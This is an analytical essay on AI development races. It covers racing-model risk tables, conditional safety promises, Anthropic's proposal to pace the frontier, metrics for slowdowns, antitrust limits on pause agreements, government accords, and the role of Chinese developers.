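| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility between teams (a higher e) raises the risk, and so does adding teams, with one exception. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It falls as skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a higher μ). The exception occurs when μ is 10, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability. The risk is then 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

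### How well the model fits today's market

The model has a single prize, and the race ends when someone wins it. Today's leaders overtake each other within weeks, and a developer in second place can still earn billions of dollars a quarter. Developers therefore lose much less by losing one round than the model assumes, so they should be able to be more cautious. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by the winner to share very large profits, which would also reduce what a developer loses by coming second.

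The prize could grow if self-improving AI made a small lead permanent. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI. A company that believes this has incentives much closer to those in the model.

Dario Amodei argues that safety attracts staff as well as slowing a developer down, and that rivals then copy the practices that attracted them, which he calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had made them choose Anthropic. Those companies almost always became more interested in it, he writes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that Anthropic makes its rivals go faster by competing for the lead.

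Real developers also make many decisions over several years, whereas the teams in the model choose once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises newer work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. The older finding that ignorance is safer may hold for teams that cannot make agreements, but companies that want to slow down together need to see what the others are doing.

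Some experimental evidence suggests that competition itself makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A laboratory game has much lower stakes than a company's future, but Google behaved similarly when it hurried to release Bard after ChatGPT's success.

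### Promising alone, or only with others

An extension of the racing model shows how the number of rivals affects what one developer can promise. Suppose one team commits to complete safety before the others choose. The others see and believe this commitment, then each chooses what is best for itself. As in the first example, μ and e are both 1, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's.

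| Teams | Who promises complete safety | Payoff of a team that promises | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody | 0.25 (each team) | 50% |
| 2 | One team | 0.33 | 12% |
| 2 | Both | 0.50 | 0% |
| 3 | Nobody | 0.11 (each team) | 67% |
| 3 | One team | 0.04 | 50% |
| 3 | All three | 0.33 | 0% |

With one rival, the promise benefits the team that makes it, because the rival can cut fewer corners and still keep up. The rival raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.82. With two rivals, the promise hurts the team, because the other two still have to race each other. They raise their safety levels only from 0.33 to 0.48, and the careful team wins less than 4% of the time.

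Rivals must also believe the promise. In the two-team case, if the rival ignores it and stays at 0.5, the careful team's payoff falls to 0.13 and the risk falls only to 44%.

A promise that binds only if rivals join avoids this loss, and every team does better if all keep it. But each team can then gain by cheating. Cheating can raise a team's payoff from 0.50 to 0.54 when there are two teams and from 0.33 to 0.44 when there are three, so the temptation grows with the number of teams.

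Conditional promises can also fail without any cheating. If every developer promises to slow down once the others do, all of them can keep their word while none slows down. To prevent this, the promise needs a clear trigger, such as a date or a list of companies that must sign. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests instead that a developer set its own speed limit but be allowed to exceed it to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The developer then has to slow down first and justify any exception. How much this limit restrains the developer depends largely on who decides that the competitor is less cautious.

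### Anthropic's plan to pace the frontier

Anthropic has moved towards conditional promises during 2026. After dropping its promise to pause in February, it called in June for a way to slow or pause development collectively, according to Quartz (2026). In late July, Fortune (2026) covered an open letter in which AI companies' staff asked for every company to follow the same rules at the same time. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed it, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

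Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps that September:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. He does not want to stop training models. He changed his mind about slowing down partly because AI was speeding up AI research and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in.

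Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since started working with embedded evaluators. Its prospectus presents the rest as a task for the whole industry. This division is reasonable if there are several rivals. Evaluators slow Anthropic down only a little and can make its other promises believable. But Anthropic has not promised to act alone on the step that would disadvantage it most.

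Trent (2026) recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within hours. Their support required no sacrifice from them until someone set a limit. Trent suspects that the proposal is meant to protect Anthropic from competitors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to the timing of the June proposal, which came days after Anthropic reportedly filed confidentially to go public.

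Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on the rules. A speed limit that affects only the most advanced models would let followers catch up, which would be bad for Anthropic. Requiring expensive audits of every developer would hurt small companies more than large ones.

### Measuring whether anyone has slowed down

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that a limit based on it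 would have several drawbacks.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the compute that companies spend on improving their models. A company could try to evade this limit by calling its research "safety" or "product development", so they would rather the definition include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Counting everything a developer does would be simplest, but it would restrict safety research.

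Companies also have to show outsiders information that they would like to keep from competitors. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because that evidence might help other developers. Rivals therefore had to trust METR's judgement. A shared evaluator with access to every company could compare them without passing on their secrets.

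### Would fewer developers be safer?

If competition makes developers less careful, merging them might help. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers. In their model, a single team has nobody to race, so it takes every precaution.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024) considered the extreme case of a single Western developer in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* A single project would end the race between Western developers, but they could not tell whether it would ease or worsen the race with China. Combining the West's chips might give it a longer lead, but the project might also frighten China into a larger effort. They were also unsure about the effect on security, since one project would be easier to guard but more attractive to spies. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, and they leaned against it for that reason.

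Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought private companies could not protect their secrets from foreign states, and that a government-led project with a secure lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023), went further and proposed an international project that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would also remove the race between countries, but only if China and others agreed, and it would concentrate power even more.

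The number of developers judging safety independently can also raise or lower the risk that a dangerous model is released. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe. If three developers decide independently, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 27%. If all three must agree before any of them releases it, the chance is 0.1%. Several developers are safer than one only if a warning from any of them can stop the others. In practice, the benefit would be smaller than in this example because developers use similar methods and would often make the same mistakes.

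If there were only one frontier AI project, its staff could not do the same work elsewhere and its customers would have no other supplier. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's refusal had little effect on the military because other companies were willing to help. A refusal by the only developer would have had a far greater effect, but a project under government control might have been unable to refuse.

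On balance, an enforceable agreement between separate companies seems better than a merger because it could remove much of the pressure to race while leaving several groups of people able to object. The three leading developers are few enough to make such an agreement plausible, as long as Meta and SpaceXAI join before they catch up.

### What competition law allows

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and this could include agreeing to delay better models. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent the kind of pause Anthropic suggested in June.

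A good motive may not be enough to make an agreement among competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. The rule is sensible because companies that meet to discuss slowing down could also use the meetings to keep prices high.

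Each developer may still slow down on its own, and companies may jointly ask Congress for a law. They also have more freedom to develop common safety tests than to agree on release dates. Pachocki's proposal that each company adopt the limits individually is consistent with these rules, but a court could still find an agreement if the companies had settled the limits together.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law or impose the same limit on every developer. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. But the act is meant to strengthen defence production and supply, so it is an awkward basis for a slowdown.

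*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an older proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, includes a version that relies less on direct agreements between developers. One auditor tests several developers' models, and each developer promises the auditor that it will pause if any of the models proves too dangerous. The developers would not negotiate with each other, but a court might still ask whether the auditor was simply a go-between.

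### What governments have offered instead

Governments have so far offered reviews and audits, but no common limit on how fast developers can advance. A US executive order in June set up a voluntary programme that lets the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before their release to other trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). An earlier proposal would have allowed 90 days.

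The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are now putting it into practice. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

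The Accord's main strength is that it includes all five Western frontier developers, so none of them can easily say that a rival has avoided the same audits. But its deadlines don't require anyone to slow down, and a company could leave without breaking any law.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic turned the Call into a promise to stop development, Google's absence would limit the delay to a few weeks.

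Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for the industry. Such a body could choose the tests and update them faster than a legislature could. American stockbrokers have a similar body, FINRA, an industry-funded regulator that writes and enforces rules under a federal agency's supervision. Supervision would be important for AI too, because a body that depended on three or four companies for money and expertise would find it hard to punish one of them.

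### If Chinese developers do not join

A Western agreement to slow or stop development would lose much of its effect once Chinese developers caught up. Suppose they are six months behind and keep up their present speed. If Western developers stop, Chinese developers catch up in six months. If Western developers continue at half speed, Chinese developers catch up in a year, but by then the frontier has advanced as far as it would have in six months at full speed. In both cases, the West can delay the frontier by only six months before it loses its lead.

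Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. A Western agreement could not provide that time unless the Chinese developers also slowed down or were further behind than they seem. He therefore wants to combine talks with China with continued controls on chip exports, which could lengthen the lead. But the controls could make China less willing to cooperate.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the two countries would leave less time for safety research, make cooperation on it harder and encourage secrecy. As a first step, the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help them respond to an accident, but it does not let either check how fast the other is advancing.

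Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the assumption among supporters of racing that each country does best by going fast whatever the other does. They argue that racing increases the danger to the country that races and provokes the other side to race too, and that victory may be worth less than supporters expect. If they are right, the United States could benefit from slowing down somewhat even without a treaty. But their conclusion depends on how likely a disaster is, and a government that thinks the risk is small will still worry more about losing its lead.
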